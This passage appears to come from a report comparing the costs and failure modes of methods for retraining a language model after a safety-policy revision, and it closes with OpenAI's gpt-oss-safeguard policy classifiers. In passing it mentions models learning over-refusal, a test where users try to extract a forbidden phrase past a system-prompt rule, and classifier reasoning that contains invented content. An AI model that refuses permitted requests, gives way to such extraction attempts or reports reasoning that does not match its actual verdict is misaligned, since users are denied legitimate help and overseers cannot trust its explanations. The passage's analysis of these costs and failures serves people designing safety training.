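The hypothetical health revision affects 1,500 of the developer's 10,000 preference pairs. The example also assumes the developer wants 300 new requests near the revised boundary, about as many per category as Mu and colleagues needed to fit an RBR's weights. All the expert hours are assumptions, and every total includes the 40 hours of evaluation that every method requires.

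With new human labels, annotators rate four answers to each of 1,800 requests. These 7,200 ratings become 9,000 with rework and cost $45,000. Experts spend 80 hours writing instructions and auditing the labels. Sampling the answers costs about $100. Mu and colleagues estimated that training would take at most five days on 16 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is 1,920 GPU-hours or $5,760.

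An RBR needs no annotators. Experts spend 40 hours on the rules and the grader's prompts. They spend another 10 hours labeling 120 answers to check the rules and prompts. The model calls cost about $350, mostly because the grader checks up to 21 propositions for each of the 6,700 safety conversations in reinforcement learning (RL). Training costs the same $5,760, since fitting the weights is nearly free.

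Deliberative alignment requires regenerating the reasoning and answers for the 1,800 requests. If only 6% of drafts pass the filter, as in STAR-1, the developer has to generate and grade about 30,000 drafts, which costs $630. Grading in RL adds about $50, and training again costs $5,760. The total includes 20 expert hours for rewriting the paragraph and reading samples.

TRACE needs 20,000 grader verdicts on the old pairs, which cost $140. For about $3, a model can write corrections for the 200 pairs that have no acceptable answer. The published tests by Sen Sharma and colleagues used 20,000 pairs, which would cost $280 to judge at the same rate. The estimate assumes 100 GPU-hours, because TRACE uses no RL, and 20 expert hours for checking verdicts.

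SpecAlign costs still less in model calls, at about $28 for the 720 pairs of its largest specification. Two judge models account for about two-thirds of that. Wang and colleagues' figure excludes failed attempts, which run for five rounds, while successful ones average two. If half of all attempts failed and cost scaled with rounds, a pair would cost about 13 cents and the full set about $96. That would still be a small part of the total, which assumes 50 GPU-hours and 20 expert hours.

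The elapsed times suppose two experts working full time and, for human labels, ten annotators who each put in 30 hours a week.

| Method | Money | Expert hours | Elapsed time | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | $68,900 | 120 | 5 weeks | Unbalanced labels teach over-refusal |
| RBR | $19,600 | 90 | 2 weeks | The grader misjudges whether an answer fully complies |
| Deliberative alignment | $15,400 | 60 | 2 weeks | One misread exception gets into both the data and the reward |
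| TRACE | $9,400 | 60 | 1 week | No examples near the new boundary, and weak resistance to attacks |
| SpecAlign | $9,200 | 60 | 1 week | The old model writes refusals as its "better" answers |
| Policy in the prompt, no retraining | $9,000, plus a charge per query | 60 | 4 days | Earlier training overrides the text |

Expert time makes up over half the cost of every method except human labeling. TRACE and SpecAlign differ by less than the cost of two expert hours, which is too little to rank them under these assumptions. The costs also don't measure quality. TRACE is cheap partly because it skips RL and partly because it gives up somewhat more compliance than full retraining does.

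### Which assumptions matter

Using human labels would cost $41,900 at $2 a rating and $113,900 at $10. Even the low figure is more than twice the cost of the RBR, so the RBR is cheaper under either guess about annotators' pay.

Moving every call to a model priced at $10 and $50 would multiply the cost of model calls by five, adding about $1,400 to the RBR and $2,700 to deliberative alignment. A grader that misapplies the policy can cost more. If the developer discovers the error only after RL, it has to fix the prompt and train again, which costs another $5,760 and takes another five days.

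Model size matters far more. Suppose training compute cost 100 times as much, which is still an assumption but a more realistic one for a large commercial model. The human-label route would then cost about $639,000, the RBR $590,000 and deliberative alignment $586,000. At that scale, using 98% fewer human labels would reduce the total cost by 8%.

This reverses if the developer was going to retrain anyway, because a revision that waits for the next scheduled run adds no training cost. Without training costs, the three methods cost about $63,100, $13,800 and $9,700. But the deployed model follows the old rule until the scheduled run ends.

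### A new refusal style and a new category

A revision might change only style, requiring hard refusals to give a reason and suggest an alternative. Nobody has to decide a new boundary, so the estimate falls to 20 hours for evaluation and 10 hours for rule-writing (40 for human labels). But the change affects every request that calls for a hard refusal. Mu and colleagues had 2,679 such requests in their training data, more than the number covered by the whole health revision.

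In the other test, the developer would add a category, such as requests for advertisements that play on parents' worries about school results. Mu and colleagues spread 6,700 requests over nine categories. At that rate, a forbidden category and its permitted neighbor would need about 1,500 requests. The estimate adds 60 expert hours for every method to settle the boundary, update the classifier that sorts requests and write new tests.

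| Method | Style only | Health revision | New category |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | $81,900 | $68,900 | $70,300 |
| RBR | $10,600 | $19,600 | $28,600 |
| Deliberative alignment | $11,200 | $15,400 | $24,300 |
| TRACE | $5,000 | $9,400 | Cannot do it alone |
| SpecAlign | $4,700 | $9,200 | $18,200 |
| Policy in the prompt (before query charges) | $4,500 | $9,000 | $18,000 |

Human labels cost about eight times as much as an RBR for the style change, three and a half times as much for the health revision, and two and a half times as much for the new category. The automated methods save money on applying a decision to many requests, but they save much less when the hard part is making the decision.

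The RBR and deliberative alignment also switch order, though the difference is small. The RBR is cheaper for the style rule because "suggests an alternative" is an easy proposition to check, while deliberative alignment has to regenerate the answer to every refused request and discard most of the drafts. Deliberative alignment is cheaper for the health revision because the calculation assigns it 30 fewer expert hours. That advantage would disappear if a developer's specification needed as much testing as an RBR's rules.

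TRACE handles the style change only with the optional corrections, because both answers in most refusal pairs will be in the old style. For the new category, it can find old answers that now break a rule, but the old data has few or no requests to learn the right response from.

Human labels can still be the cheapest choice for a very narrow fix. Each request costs $25 with rework, and a rule costs $150 for each extra expert hour it takes to write and test, plus about $350 in model calls. With $R$ requests and $\Delta H$ extra hours, labels are cheaper than an RBR if

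$$25R < 150\,\Delta H + 350.$$

If the rule takes 30 hours longer than briefing the annotators, the limit is about 190 requests. If it takes no longer, the limit is 14. A single exception for repeating a printed dose could fall above or below the limit, depending on how hard it is to get a grader to apply it.

### Leaving the model alone

A developer can also put the revised policy into the system prompt without retraining the model. The change takes effect as soon as the new prompt is live, but the developer pays for the extra text on every query for as long as the model is in use.

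Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a token is about 0.75 words, so a 3,000-word policy takes about 4,000 tokens. At $2 per million input tokens that adds 0.8 cents to each query. Retraining pays for itself after

$$q^* = \frac{C_{\text{retrain}} - C_{\text{prompt}}}{c}$$

queries, where $c$ is the added cost per query. Subtracting $C_{\text{prompt}}$ takes out the $9,000 of writing and evaluation that both routes need.

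Prompt caching greatly reduces $c$, because the provider stores the processed policy text and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for cache reads on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which brings the cost of the policy text down to 0.08 cents a query. OpenAI charges half that for GPT-6.1 Sol, or 0.04 cents.

Caching discounts only the input, however. If a model reasons over the policy before answering and writes 300 extra tokens, the output costs another 0.3 cents. The total is then 0.38 cents with caching and 1.1 cents without, so caching cuts the bill by about two-thirds instead of nine-tenths.

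| Retraining method | Break-even, no caching | Break-even, with caching | Break-even, with caching and 300 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | 7.5 million | 75 million | 16 million |
| RBR | 1.3 million | 13 million | 2.8 million |
| Deliberative alignment | 800,000 | 8 million | 1.7 million |
| TRACE | 55,000 | 550,000 | 120,000 |
| SpecAlign | 22,000 | 220,000 | 47,000 |

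A consumer chatbot with 10 million queries a day would pass all of these break-even points within eight days. A company with 1,000 queries a day would need over three and a half years to recover the cost of an RBR even without caching, and the policy would probably have changed again by then. An 80% cut in model prices, like the one in July, multiplies the number of queries needed to break even by five.

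The cached figures assume steady traffic. Writing text to Anthropic's five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. A service with two queries an hour would nearly always pay for a write, so it would spend 25% more than without caching. OpenAI offers a 12-hour cache on GPT-6.1 Sol at $5 per million tokens written. For 24 queries spread over 12 hours, one write and 23 reads cost about 3 cents, compared with 19 cents uncached.

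A developer can also put the new policy in the prompt as a stopgap during retraining, which adds more to the total cost the longer retraining takes. At a million queries a day, the cached policy costs $800 a day, which would add $28,000 over a five-week wait for human labels and $11,200 over a two-week wait for an RBR.

The developer can cut the charge per affected query by a factor of ten by including only the 300 words on health in the prompt, and only when a classifier identifies a health question. This requires a classifier that already reflects the new policy.

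What a model learned in training can also override the policy text in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that deleting a rule from their reward model's policy text did little, and that an explicit permission worked much better but not completely. Users can also try to get around the prompt. In one OpenAI test, a system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get the phrase anyway. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the open chat models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b withheld the phrase 78% and 64% of the time. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. Still, a rule in a prompt is more vulnerable if it tightens the policy than if it loosens it, because users have a reason to get around a tighter rule.

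OpenAI's price list includes fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and only for existing users, so a business that builds on one of OpenAI's newer hosted models has to rely on the prompt or on a filter outside the model.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. The developer can revise the policy between calls. An ordinary classifier learns the rule from thousands of labeled examples rather than from the policy itself, so it needs retraining when the rule changes.

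The models are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. They follow an approach OpenAI first developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can update policies in production with this tool faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

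The accuracy figures look poor partly because OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's verdicts matched the experts' labels under all of them.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

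The measure is strict, since 46.3% overall would mean 92.6% on each policy if there were ten policies and the errors were independent. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b, the model that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b started from, is more informative. Training to read policies raised the score by about 14 points, which supports the view that developers shouldn't assume an ordinary model will apply an unfamiliar policy well.

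OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models, so a developer with a complex and stable rule may prefer to pay for the labels. It also says the models are slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth checking, and sometimes lets Safety Reasoner finish its review after the user has received the answer.

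These models classify content, and OpenAI recommends against having users chat with them. A developer could use one as the filter around a chatbot, as the classifier that sorts training requests, or as the grader in any of the retraining methods. As a filter, it can enforce a tighter health policy within hours, but not a looser one.

OpenAI did not train the models to keep their written reasoning accurate, and it warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A developer who reads the reasoning to find out why a verdict changed after a policy revision should therefore test the explanation, for example by removing the clause it cites and running the same item again.
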